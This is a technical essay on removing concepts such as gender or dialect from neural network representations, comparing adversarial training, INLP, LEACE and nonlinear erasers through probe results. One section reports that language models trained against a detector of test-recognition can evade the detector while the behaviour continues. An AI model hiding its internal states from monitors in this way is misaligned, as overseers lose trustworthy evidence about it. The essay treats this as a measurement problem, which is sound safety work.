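In a real encoder, the task also affects the weights and there are hundreds of dimensions, so neat circles are unlikely. But the toy example does show the instability that people often complain about in adversarial training. Each step multiplies a² + b² by 1 + s², so the circle widens instead of closing in on zero. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and *BLIND* (2022) abandoned it for its task as unstable and impractical.

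A second gap is that the encoder is corrected only through the adversary's current weights, so training doesn't penalise it for keeping a clue that the adversary isn't using at that moment. Rare words may be an example. Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in the tweets for which their probes identified the writer's race most consistently than in tweets on which the probes disagreed. They attribute this to such words appearing too seldom in training for the encoder to neutralise them. But when they combined parts of a leaky encoder and a better-guarded one, most of the leakage came from the component that reads the words in sequence, and less from the vectors for individual words.

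Ganin and Lempitsky had already noted that the adversary's loss measures how different two groups' representations are only if the adversary is the best possible one, a condition that fails here. Otherwise the loss gives only a lower bound on that difference, as any trained probe does. In *TEMPER*, a study of face recognition, Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) therefore do not accept a classifier at chance as evidence of removal. A probe at chance doesn't prove removal either, but it is better evidence than an adversary at chance because the encoder wasn't trained to defeat that probe.

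### Does the recovered signal transfer?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, raised a different doubt in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). A probe uses any correlation it finds, including those that occur by chance in one sample. If the probe fails on other people's text, it may have learned quirks of the dataset rather than gender.

They repeated the gender and age experiments with a held-out set of tweets by new authors. After adversarial training, probes still reached 53.7 per cent accuracy for gender and 53.5 for age, slightly but significantly above chance. The same probes predicted gender with 52.6 per cent accuracy on tweets by 100 newly labelled authors, 50.7 on a crowd-labelled Twitter set, and between 48 and 50 on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media. Twenty-eight people who rated the most confidently classified tweets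 couldn't tell the men's from the women's either.

This is a sound criticism of how Elazar and Goldberg measured leakage. A probe tested only within the sample it was trained on can overstate what a deployed model would reveal about people outside that sample.

This is much weaker evidence that adversarial removal works. The probes trained on the encoder that had never faced an adversary also mostly failed to transfer, scoring about 50 to 52 per cent for gender on the same outside collections. If there was hardly any transferable gender signal to begin with, its absence afterwards doesn't show that the adversary removed it. Age on blogs is an exception, since the probe scored 50.6 per cent without adversarial training and 55.1 per cent with it. Barrett and colleagues also left out race, where the leakage was largest and where the labels reflect a dialect that affects everything a person writes.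 They call their results "orthogonal" to the main finding of 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove the concept.

A study of face recognition provides more direct evidence against the objection. Öztürk and colleagues trained an encoder to hide gender in the vectors that a face-recognition system stores. At four settings of λ, from 10 to 10,000, the classifier trained with the encoder never exceeded 51.8 per cent. A separate probe reached at least 62.2 per cent on a different dataset, with people who were not in its training data. The gap was probably wider because the jointly trained classifier received vectors with random noise added, whereas the probe received the clean vectors that the system would store.

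### Better adversaries, and doing without one

Adversarial training can still improve a model's behaviour. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (2018) reports that adversarial training cut gender leakage in image-recognition models by more than 53 per cent in one set of experiments and 67 per cent in another, while blacking out faces barely reduced it.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, also used tweets and an ensemble of adversaries. They found that adversaries differing only in their random starts use much the same features, so they added a penalty that pushes each one to use different features. They trained a sentiment classifier on data in which dialect and sentiment were correlated, and measured how much more often it correctly classified positive tweets in one dialect than in the other. That gap was 31.8 percentage points with no adversary,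 13.0 with one and 8.4 with the diverse set. Accuracy on the task also rose, from 71.6 to 74.5 per cent.

A linear probe on the same model's last hidden layer identified the dialect 85.6 per cent of the time without an adversary and 84.5 per cent with the diverse set of adversaries. The classifier had become much fairer, but the dialect was almost as easy to recover from its representation as before. In terms of the four claims, the training moved the model towards disuse but barely improved its guardedness. Han and colleagues attributed this partly to the large pretrained network underneath, which they had frozen. The result might be good enough for a team that cares only about the classifier's decisions, but it is not good enough for a company that stores or shares the vectors.

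Recent studies keep finding that a fresh probe recovers the concept better than the adversary does. *PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six adversarial methods on motion-sensor recordings, with the wearer's gender as the concept. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is the accuracy possible on the untouched recordings, the methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18, while fresh classifiers scored between 56 and 66. An attacker only needs to be able to run labelled examples through the system and train a classifier on the outputs.

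*TEMPER* reports that increasing the adversary's weight can make gender easier to recover. In a stripped-down version of the method that started from random weights, a probe read gender with 66.3 per cent accuracy without an adversary and 71.8 per cent with an adversary at a weight of 30. At that weight, the system had also nearly lost the ability to recognise faces. The full method does far better. It starts from the directions along which faces vary most, and it penalises changes in how similar two pictures of the same person look. It also trains the adversary on stored vectors from earlier steps, so that the encoder can't move gender back to a place where the adversary no longer detects it. The first two measures account for most of the gain. With the full method, the strongest of four kinds of probe read gender with at most 52.5 per cent accuracy, while the system recognised 82.4 per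 cent of genuine matches, down from 97.6 per cent, at a rate of one false match in a thousand.

The method looked close to chance (25 per cent) for ethnicity until Öztürk and colleagues trained probes on data from the test collection. Probe accuracy in one setting then rose from 36.2 to 53.4 per cent. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) found a similar but smaller effect in networks that compress images for transmission. A larger probe, trained ten times as long, raised the measured leakage of an adversarial method on face pictures from 0.552 to 0.571, but did not raise the leakage of a method that applies an erasure step inside the training loop.

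Some researchers have dropped the adversary. Chen and colleagues use a network to replace each recording with another real one, chosen so that the useful label can still be predicted but the private one cannot. On the motion data, a fresh classifier scored 0 for gender, and the useful label, the wearer's activity, kept 98 per cent of its predictability. On faces, the score for gender was 4.9, compared with 83 or more for all six adversarial methods, but features that the system had not been told to preserve became harder to predict. Whether a face was rated attractive, for example, kept only 58 per cent of its predictability. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, compared several approaches and concluded that most well-known methods fail to remove demographic information. They suspect that this failure partly explains earlier reports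 of fairer models, because the one method that did remove the information made predictions much worse where the groups differed in their outcomes.

### When the detector becomes the training signal

The same reasoning applies to safety training. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects when a language model recognises a test, and adds the probe's output to the training loss to remove that recognition. If the probe detects nothing after training, the model may have stopped recognising tests, or it may still recognise them but represent this in a form the probe misses. The probe's output was evidence about the model before training, but now it mainly shows that the training reached its target. In some cases, training language models against detectors of their internal states has produced models that evade the detector while the unwanted behaviour continues.

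A developer can weaken a detector's value as evidence without including it in the loss. Someone who trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the lowest detector score has also optimised against the detector, though less efficiently. The relevant test is a probe that is fitted after the weights are final and played no part in training the model or choosing between versions.

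## Projecting out the directions a linear probe can use

Adversarial training changes a whole encoder and offers no guarantee. Another approach takes less compute because it leaves the trained network unchanged and edits the vectors it produces. The developer finds the directions from which a linear probe can predict the concept, then removes them from the vectors. One version of this method has a proof of exactly what the removal achieves, which also shows its limits.

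### One direction for gender

The approach began with word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied embeddings trained on Google News. There, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can solve analogies. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

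Bolukbasi and colleagues scored each word's bias by its position along the direction from "she" to "he". To remove the bias, they took ten pairs such as "woman" and "man" and found the main direction g along which the words in each pair differ. They then set the component along g to zero for every word that is gender-neutral by definition, but not for words such as "mother". Finally, they made the neutral words equally close to both members of each gendered pair.

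They knew that gender could also link two gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" lies much closer to "softball" than to "football", and by their estimate gender accounts for 67 per cent of its association with "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" was no longer among the five occupations nearest the "softball" end of the axis between the two sports. But they did not measure how much of this indirect bias remained across the vocabulary.

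Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested these vectors and a second set from Zhao and colleagues (2018), who had trained embeddings to concentrate gender in one coordinate that a user can then drop. They labeled each word's gender by its position on the he–she direction before any debiasing.

- Clustering: an algorithm sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups by distance alone, without seeing the labels.
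- Neighbours: for each word, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours had been male-biased, and correlated the count with the word's original bias. They repeated this for a list of professions.
- Classification: a nonlinear classifier learned gender from 1,000 strongly biased words and predicted it for 4,000 others.

| Test | Bolukbasi, before | Bolukbasi, after | Zhao, ordinary training | Zhao, debiased training |
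|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Men's and women's names also kept statistically significant associations with career and family words, and with science, mathematics and the arts, in both sets of vectors.

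A line of algebra explains why so little changed. If g has length one, deleting it from two word vectors w and u changes their similarity from w·u to

w·u − (w·g)(u·g).

If "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a component of 0.3 along g, projecting out g lowers their similarity by only 0.09. They stay neighbours, and so do most other neighbouring pairs. Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the he–she direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it.

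The classification figures come from the most biased words in the vocabulary, so accuracy on ordinary words would probably be lower. Neighbour counts are also an awkward measure of success, because "chemist" and "physicist" may both have started out male-biased and should stay close even in an embedding free of gender.

### Letting a classifier choose the directions

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which replaces the hand-picked direction with learned ones.

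1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the vectors. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Delete the direction w from every vector. The classifier's score is now the same for all of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no new classifier beats always guessing the most common class.

Each new direction is at right angles to all earlier ones, so a single matrix can remove all the directions at once. For a concept with two values, each round removes one dimension.

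On word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP cut a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100 to 49.3 per cent. Removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4 per cent, while removing ten directions taken from pairs like "he" and "she" lowered it only to 80.7 per cent. After INLP, the clusters no longer matched gender, and the associations with names were no longer significant. But the neighbour correlation for professions fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected the network to succeed, because INLP targets only linear classifiers.

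Repeated rounds of projection can also remove useful information. "Null It Out" used 300 classifiers on BERT representations of biographies, removing 300 of the 768 dimensions. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent, while the average gap between the classifier's success rates for men and women fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

INLP needs so many rounds partly because the direction that best predicts a concept may not be the direction in which the classes differ on average. *LEACE* illustrates this with four points in its appendix. Let A and Z be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the representation be (A, A + Z). The points for Z = 1 are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and for Z = −1 they are (1, 0) and (−1, −2). A linear classifier can read Z perfectly by subtracting the first coordinate from the second. Deleting that direction turns both coordinates into A +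 Z/2, which still averages 0.5 for one class and −0.5 for the other. INLP therefore needs a second round, which moves every point to (0, 0) and so also erases A, even though A contained no information about Z.

The class averages here are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so deleting the second coordinate alone would have been enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposes this method, which deletes the direction that joins the two class means. On word vectors, one such projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds, and a small neural network scored slightly lower after it than after INLP (81.6 against 85.0 per cent).

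They also explained why INLP had appeared to improve the embeddings, raising the correlation between word similarities and human judgements from 0.373 to 0.489. The single projection left the correlation at 0.373, but following it with several random projections produced the same improvement as INLP, so the gain had nothing to do with gender. Interpretability researchers who use INLP to test whether a model relies on a concept therefore can't attribute all of the resulting change to that concept, because some of it comes from deleting arbitrary directions.

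### Equal means, zero covariance

*LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure, turned the aim of equal means into a theorem. A representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same mean vector. This is the same as saying that the covariance between the representation and the concept is zero. If Z is coded 0 or 1 and a share p of the examples have Z = 1, then

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

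where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two class means, so the covariance vanishes only when the means coincide.

Equal class means are enough to prevent a linear probe from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess, because the usual training losses are convex. When the class means are equal, any linear score has the same average in both classes. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. Replacing every score with this shared average therefore can't increase the loss, and the result is a constant guess.

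Equal class means are also necessary. When a logistic probe starts at the best constant guess, with all its weights at zero, the gradient of its loss with respect to those weights is −Cov(X, Z). If the class means differ, this covariance is not zero, and a small step along it lowers the loss below that of the constant guess.

Many edits equalise the means. LEACE is the one that moves the representations least, in average squared distance, among all edits that apply a fixed matrix and add a constant. For a concept with two values it is

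r(x) = x − s · s'S⁻¹(x − m) / (s'S⁻¹s),

where the prime turns a column of numbers into a row, so that s'S⁻¹(x − m) is a single number. The parts do the following:

- m is the mean of all the representations, and x − m is how far this one departs from it.
- s is the covariance between each coordinate and the concept. It points along the difference between the class means, and the eraser moves every vector along this line only.
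- S is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. S⁻¹s contains the weights of a least-squares regression that predicts Z from X. Thus s'S⁻¹(x − m) is the best linear estimate of how far this example's Z lies above its average.
- s'S⁻¹s sets the scale. With it, the covariance between r(X) and Z is s − s(s'S⁻¹s)/(s'S⁻¹s), which is zero.

In the four-point example, s is (0, 1) and the eraser turns (A, A + Z) into (A, A). Setting the second coordinate to zero would give (A, 0), which removes Z equally well but doubles the average squared distance the points move. LEACE keeps the part of the second coordinate that the first can predict.

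LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP when a concept has many values. *LEACE* repeated an earlier experiment that erased parts of speech from BERT, one layer at a time, and measured how much worse the model became at filling in missing words. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of parts of speech. The damage peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE, so the conclusion about where the model relies on grammar depended on the erasure method.

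### The formula by hand

Let Z be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the representation be

X = (Z + e₁, 0.5Z + e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The first coordinate is the stronger clue. If the noise is bell-shaped, guessing Z from the sign of the first coordinate is right 84 per cent of the time, and the best combination of both coordinates is right 87 per cent of the time. Deleting the first coordinate would leave the second, which is right 69 per cent of the time.

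The mean m is (0, 0), and the covariance of the coordinates with Z is s = (1, 0.5). The variances are 1 + 1 = 2 and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and the coordinates share a covariance of 0.5 through Z, so

S = [2, 0.5; 0.5, 1.25].

Its determinant is 2.25, and multiplying out gives S⁻¹s = (1, 0.5)/2.25 and s'S⁻¹s = 1.25/2.25. The eraser becomes

r(x) = x − (1, 0.5) · (x₁ + 0.5x₂)/1.25,

or, written out by coordinate,

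r(x) = (0.2x₁ − 0.4x₂, −0.4x₁ + 0.8x₂).

Now put in x₁ = Z + e₁ and x₂ = 0.5Z + e₂. In the first coordinate, 0.2Z − 0.2Z cancels. In the second, −0.4Z + 0.4Z cancels. What remains is

r(X) = (0.2e₁ − 0.4e₂) · (1, −2).

If the noise values are 0.3 and −0.2, the point is (1.3, 0.3) when Z = 1 and (−0.7, −0.7) when Z = −1. The eraser maps both points to (0.14, −0.28).

After this projection, no probe can tell the classes apart, however large it is or however many examples it is trained on, because the classes had the same noise and differed only in their means, which now coincide. The projection also removes one dimension of noise, which might have contained something useful. *LEACE* describes an alternative that would have kept that dimension by subtracting each class's own mean. That requires knowing Z for every new example, whereas the projection needs labels only when someone fits it.

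In real models, the representations of two groups seldom differ only in their means. If the representations of women's and men's biographies have the same mean but one group's are more spread out, the eraser leaves the spread unchanged and a nonlinear probe can use it.

### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem limits loss, not accuracy, so a linear classifier can still beat chance, as it did at the four corners of the square. Outliers can make its advantage much larger. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warned that a few outliers can pull a class mean far from most of its points. For example, a representation might be a single number that is 0 for every man, 1 for 90 per cent of women and −9 for the other 10 per cent. Both means are 0, so gender is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. A fitted logistic probe can only make a constant guess. Yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95 per cent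 of people correctly if the groups are the same size, and the number has an AUROC of 0.9.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues also proposed a version that replaces the mean with a kind of multidimensional median, and proved that every linear classifier must make at least a certain number of errors after it is applied. They recommend the mean in practice because computing the median takes a great deal of computation for vectors with hundreds of coordinates.

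The guarantee also applies only to the vectors at the point of the edit. The next layer of a transformer is nonlinear and can turn a difference in spread into a difference in means, which a linear probe can then detect. One response is to erase the concept at every layer.

Engineers often report that a linear probe fell to chance after erasure, but sometimes they trained and tested the probe on the same vectors they used to fit the eraser. In that case, chance is the only possible result. The eraser has made the class means in the sample exactly equal, so the best logistic probe has weights of zero and gives every example the same score. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the probe's AUROC is then 0.5 by construction. The test can catch a bug in the code, but it can't show that the erasure works on new text.

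On new examples the means will differ slightly, because the eraser used estimates of s and S. For a strong concept, He and colleagues show that the squared size of this difference, measured after rescaling the coordinates to equal variance, grows in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of fitting examples. Fitting on 5,000 biographies instead of 250,000 would make the squared difference about fifty times as large. This result assumes that new examples resemble the old ones, so an eraser fitted on biographies comes with no guarantee for cover letters. Ravfogel and colleagues made the same point about INLP.

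Among newer methods, SPLINCE also preserves the covariance with the task label, and He and colleagues' task-conditional LEACE equalises the means within each task label. Both still target only linear information. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) therefore claims better task preservation at the same level of linear leakage, not complete removal.

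### From guarded vectors to a model's answers

Many people erase a concept so that later decisions won't depend on it. As the four corners showed, a classifier with four options can reveal gender from linearly guarded vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues, in their later paper on log-linear guardedness, proved a limit on the leakage for yes-or-no decisions under certain conditions. "Log-linear" refers to models, such as logistic regression, that compute linear scores and convert them to probabilities.

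The argument for two options is short. Suppose half the people are women, and no linear classifier guesses gender with an accuracy more than ε above 50 per cent. A linear classifier that accepts or rejects applicants is one of these classifiers, because anyone can treat its answers as guesses about gender. If its acceptance rates for women and men differ by Δ, those guesses are right with probability 1/2 + Δ/2. So Δ can't exceed 2ε. If ε is 2 percentage points, the acceptance rates differ by at most 4 points. (The paper gives the bound as 4ε because it adds the gap in acceptances to the gap in rejections.)

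This bound depends on accuracy, but LEACE controls loss. In the outlier example, the representation meets the LEACE condition, yet a classifier that accepts everyone above 0.5 accepts 90 per cent of women and no men. The paper also proves a bound in terms of information, but only for classifiers with two fixed levels of confidence, so their loss again depends on the number of errors. Anyone who wants the protection for yes-or-no decisions therefore has to measure the best linear accuracy on new data rather than infer it from the LEACE theorem.

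This limit does not hold with more than two options. The paper extends the four-corner example to any number of regions. If everyone within a region has the same gender, some classifier with one option per region reveals gender almost completely, however well the vectors guard it against a logistic probe.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on BERT's representations of the biographies, after a linear eraser had reduced the accuracy of logistic probes to within 2 percentage points of always guessing the majority gender. They trained a softmax classifier to sort the biographies into arbitrary groups, chosen so that a second classifier could infer gender from the group alone. A softmax classifier computes a score for each option and turns the scores into probabilities. Four to eight groups were enough to recover almost all the information about gender, while two groups recovered only a little.

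They built those groups to expose gender, so the experiment shows that a classifier can leak gender, not that one trained for an ordinary purpose will leak as much. In their test with pairs of professions, classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked much less than those designed to leak. There is some sign of a problem with all 28 professions, however. *LEACE* reports that erasure cut the gap between a profession classifier's success rates for women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased vectors raised its accuracy from 77.3 to 78.1 per cent, but also widened the gap to 0.158. The softmax may not be the only reason the gap widened again, since erasure over the whole dataset can leave gender differences within a single profession.

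A language model's output layer is a linear classifier with tens of thousands of options. It multiplies the final vector by a matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Erasing gender from the final vector with LEACE makes each token's average logit the same for women's and men's biographies, but its average probability can still differ.

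Suppose a token's logit is 0 in every man's biography, and either 4 or −4, with equal chance, in a woman's. Let all the other tokens together contribute a constant 20 to the softmax. The token's probability is

exp(logit) / (exp(logit) + 20),

which is 4.8 per cent for every man. For women it is 73.2 per cent half the time and 0.1 per cent the rest of the time, an average of 36.6. The average logits are identical, but the model produces the token nearly eight times as often for women. To find out whether erasure at the last layer has made the text independent of gender, an evaluator has to compare the probabilities or the generated text.

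## What nonlinear probes still recover

LEACE leaves some differences between groups in place, and a probe that can square or multiply coordinates can use them. The simplest such difference is in spread.

### Same mean, different spread

Suppose a representation consists of d independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in men's biographies and 4 in women's. The two groups are the same size. Since the means are already equal, gender is linearly guarded and LEACE changes nothing. A linear classifier with an off-centre threshold can still reach 58 per cent accuracy, because extreme values come mostly from women's biographies. Adding more coordinates doesn't improve its accuracy, because any weighted sum of them is also normally distributed, with the same ratio of variances between the groups.

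A probe that adds up the squares does far better. Let S = x₁² + … + x_d². In a group with variance v, the density at a point is

(2πv)^(−d/2) · exp(−S/(2v)).

Dividing the women's density by the men's gives 2^(−d) · exp(3S/8). The best rule answers "woman" when this ratio is above 1, which happens when

S > (8 ln 2 / 3) · d ≈ 1.85d.

With one coordinate, this rule is right for 83 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, or 66 per cent overall. With ten coordinates it is right 93 per cent of the time, and with a hundred over 99.99 per cent. As with the hundred proxies, combining many weak clues improves accuracy. S averages d for men and 4d for women, so the gap between the groups grows in proportion to d, while the spread of S within each group grows only with the square root of d.

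The groups in this example have round Gaussian distributions centred on zero and differ only in variance. Deleting directions works poorly because the variance differs along every direction. After any projection that keeps ten dimensions, a probe can still identify the group 93 per cent of the time. Dividing each vector by its length makes the groups indistinguishable to any probe, because the directions of the vectors are distributed the same way whatever the variance. The division also preserves all the information in those directions. A nonlinear edit can therefore erase a concept that no projection can, though finding this one required knowing exactly how the groups differed.

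The groups also differ in spread in real language models. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to vectors from the middle layer of 13 models and then trained a small neural network as a probe. On Mistral-7B, the probe still identified sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, with 92.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.1 per cent for always giving the more common answer. When they also deleted the two directions along which the groups' variances differed most, the accuracy fell to 55.1 per cent.

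Gender was harder to remove. Averaged over the models, the same deletion lowered the probe's accuracy only from 74.3 to 68.7 per cent, while always guessing the more common gender would score 53.9 per cent. Removing the differences in mean and the largest differences in variance therefore leaves other information about gender in the representations. Nonlinear probes have also recovered attributes from embeddings of faces and radiographs after LEACE was applied.

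### Erasing in a larger space

One response is to give the linear eraser more features. In the example, the squared coordinates average 1 for men and 4 for women, so an eraser that also received the squares could remove this difference in means. Kernel methods extend this to a very large number of features without computing each one. A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two vectors, and it equals their dot product after both are expanded into a longer list of features. A polynomial kernel of degree two covers all products of two coordinates. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to an infinite list.

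In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to erase gender from word vectors. For each of several kernels, they found the direction in the kernel's expanded space whose removal most hindered a gender classifier. They then trained a small network to turn the edited features back into ordinary word vectors. Before erasure, classifiers using each kernel identified gender more than 99 per cent of the time.

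The method helped against a classifier with the same kernel and settings, whose accuracy at predicting gender fell to an average of 59 per cent for polynomial kernels, 69 for Gaussian kernels and 75 for the related Laplace kernel. It mostly failed against other nonlinear classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings was still 98 per cent accurate. A neural network with one hidden layer reached 97 per cent whichever kernel the eraser had used. Ravfogel and colleagues had hoped to find a single space in which removing gender would stop any classifier from recovering it, and concluded that the problem was still open.

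*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that linear erasure in an expanded space stops only probes that are linear in that space. Linear erasure has the same problem there as in the original space, because classes whose expanded features have equal means can still differ in other ways. A different kernel also produces different features, which the eraser did not change.

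### Matching whole distributions

Recent methods try to make the two groups' entire distributions coincide. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measure how far apart they are with the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = E k(w, w′) + E k(m, m′) − 2 E k(w, m).

Here w and w′ are the vectors for two random women, m and m′ are the vectors for two random men, k is the Gaussian kernel, and E is the average. The result is positive if vectors resemble others from their own group more than those from the other group. It is zero only when the two groups have identical distributions.

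Their method, LEOPARD, searches for the projection that makes this quantity small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. It worked best after a version of LEACE had removed the linear signal. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, scikit-learn neural-network probes identified gender 99.4 per cent of the time before erasure. After a projection that kept 150 of the 768 dimensions, they did so 55.9 per cent of the time, while always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0 to 65.5 per cent. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1 per cent.

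A projection can remove information only by discarding whole directions, so erasing a concept that affects many of them can also remove a lot of other information. In a test on tweets, probes still predicted dialect with 57.2 per cent accuracy after LEOPARD erased it (chance was 50), and sentiment accuracy fell by 5.6 points. Two older methods that train neural networks as erasers, FaRM and KRaM, reduced probe accuracy to 53.7 per cent, while sentiment accuracy fell by only 1.9 points.

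Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, also erases with a neural network. It measures dependence by finding a smooth function of the representation and a function of the concept that vary together as strongly as possible. In the spread example, the first function could be one that rises with S. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs of functions, and with a suitable kernel it is zero only when representation and concept are independent. A small network learns to lower the HSIC between its output and gender while keeping the output dependent on the original vectors and, if the developer has task labels, on those too. A separate calculation then selects functions of the output that have no covariance with gender and preserve as much of the rest as possible. Obliviator repeats both steps many times.

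The last few points of leakage take the longest to remove. On BERT representations of biographies, the erasure method Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4 to 70 per cent, and 324 seconds to lower it from 60 per cent to chance. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator reached chance on all three of their benchmarks, while the best competing method left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance.

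Erasing dialect reduced sentiment accuracy much more when the two were correlated in the data. On tweets where dialect and sentiment were unrelated, lowering dialect accuracy to 55 per cent reduced sentiment accuracy from 75.4 to 74.5 per cent. When 80 per cent of the tweets with each sentiment came from one dialect, the same degree of erasure reduced it from 72.4 to 57.8 per cent.

### How much a perfect eraser could keep

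Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) worked out how much information can survive when an eraser removes a concept completely, and Saillenfest extends their result to continuous representations in *MUtE*. Let X be the original vector, f(X) the erased one and Z the concept. If f(X) is independent of Z, the chain rule of information theory gives

I(X; f(X)) = H(X | Z) − H(X | f(X), Z).

The information the eraser keeps is H(X | Z) minus H(X | f(X), Z). The first term is the information in the original vector X beyond the concept Z, here the person's gender, and it depends only on the data. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about X given both the erased vector f(X) and the gender. The eraser keeps the most when the second term is zero, which means the erased vector and the gender together determine the original.

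In a small example, it is possible to remove gender completely and keep all the other information. Suppose only eight vectors occur, all equally likely, four from women's biographies and four from men's. Identifying a vector takes three bits, one of which is gender. If we pair each woman's vector with a different man's and map both to the same output, the four outputs are equally common in both groups. Even a lookup table can't recover gender from these outputs, but they keep the other two bits. Deleting a direction achieves this only if the two vectors in each pair differ along that direction alone, which we would not expect in real data.

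The pairing relies on conditions that Chowdhury and colleagues state for the general case. No vector may occur in both groups, because the eraser's output depends only on the vector, which must therefore identify the group. The groups must also have the same number of possible vectors, with matching probabilities. If there were four equally likely vectors for women and three for men, the probability of any output would be a multiple of a quarter for women and of a third for men. Perfect erasure requires these probabilities to be equal, which is possible only at 0 and 1, so a perfect eraser that makes no random choices must send every vector to the same point, destroying all the information.

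The same is true of 1,000 women's vectors and 1,001 men's, but there the practical harm is negligible because nearly perfect erasure is still possible. If an eraser pairs each woman's vector with a man's, maps each pair to its own shared output, and sends the remaining man's vector to any of those outputs, the best possible probe beats chance by about 0.05 percentage points.

Not knowing the distribution is a more serious obstacle. The pairing is a table, which requires a finite set of possible vectors with probabilities known in advance. Almost every new biography produces a vector that is not in the table. A usable eraser has to learn a rule from a sample and apply it to new vectors, so the guarantee no longer holds.

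Even a perfect pairing can be useless. If the eraser pairs a female nurse with a male surgeon, the output still carries two bits of information about the original vector, but nobody can read the profession from it without knowing the gender. All perfect pairings satisfy the theory equally well, so a practical method needs another criterion to select one that pairs nurses with nurses.

### Two ways of approaching the limit

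*MUtE* pairs each vector with an estimate of what it would have been if the person's gender were different. It assumes that changing the gender mostly shifts a vector by a fixed amount. It rotates the vectors, then stretches and squeezes each coordinate, separately for women and men, so that the coordinate's values follow a standard bell curve. It repeats these steps until the two groups' distributions nearly match.

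A new example has no gender label, so a classifier predicts its gender and *MUtE* applies the transformation for that group. Saillenfest shows that misclassified examples, which get the wrong transformation, prevent the groups' distributions from matching exactly, however many rounds the procedure runs. *MUtE* therefore works best on concepts that a classifier can already identify almost perfectly, such as gender in BERT's representations of biographies. There, the accuracy of scikit-learn's neural-network probes for gender fell to about the majority rate, and profession accuracy fell from 80.0 to 70.2 per cent.

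*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn the original vector into an erased one, and a decoder to reconstruct the original from the erased vector and the true gender. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures statistical dependence, between the erased vector and gender. Because the decoder receives the gender separately, the encoder can remove it without making the reconstruction worse, while the reconstruction error pushes the encoder to keep everything else. After training, erasure requires only the encoder, so new examples don't need a gender label.

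Simai and colleagues prove that exact reconstruction and exact independence together give perfect erasure while preserving as much information as possible. Their proof covers representations with discrete values, and they assume that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept. That assumption fails for the biographies, where profession and gender are correlated. They also don't prove that training will achieve exact reconstruction or exact independence.

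In practice, the method keeps more of the useful information than competing methods do. The table shows results on BERT representations of biographies, where always guessing the more common gender would be right about 54 per cent of the time. The studies used different classifiers and split the data differently, so a gap of a point or two between rows means little.

| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
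|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
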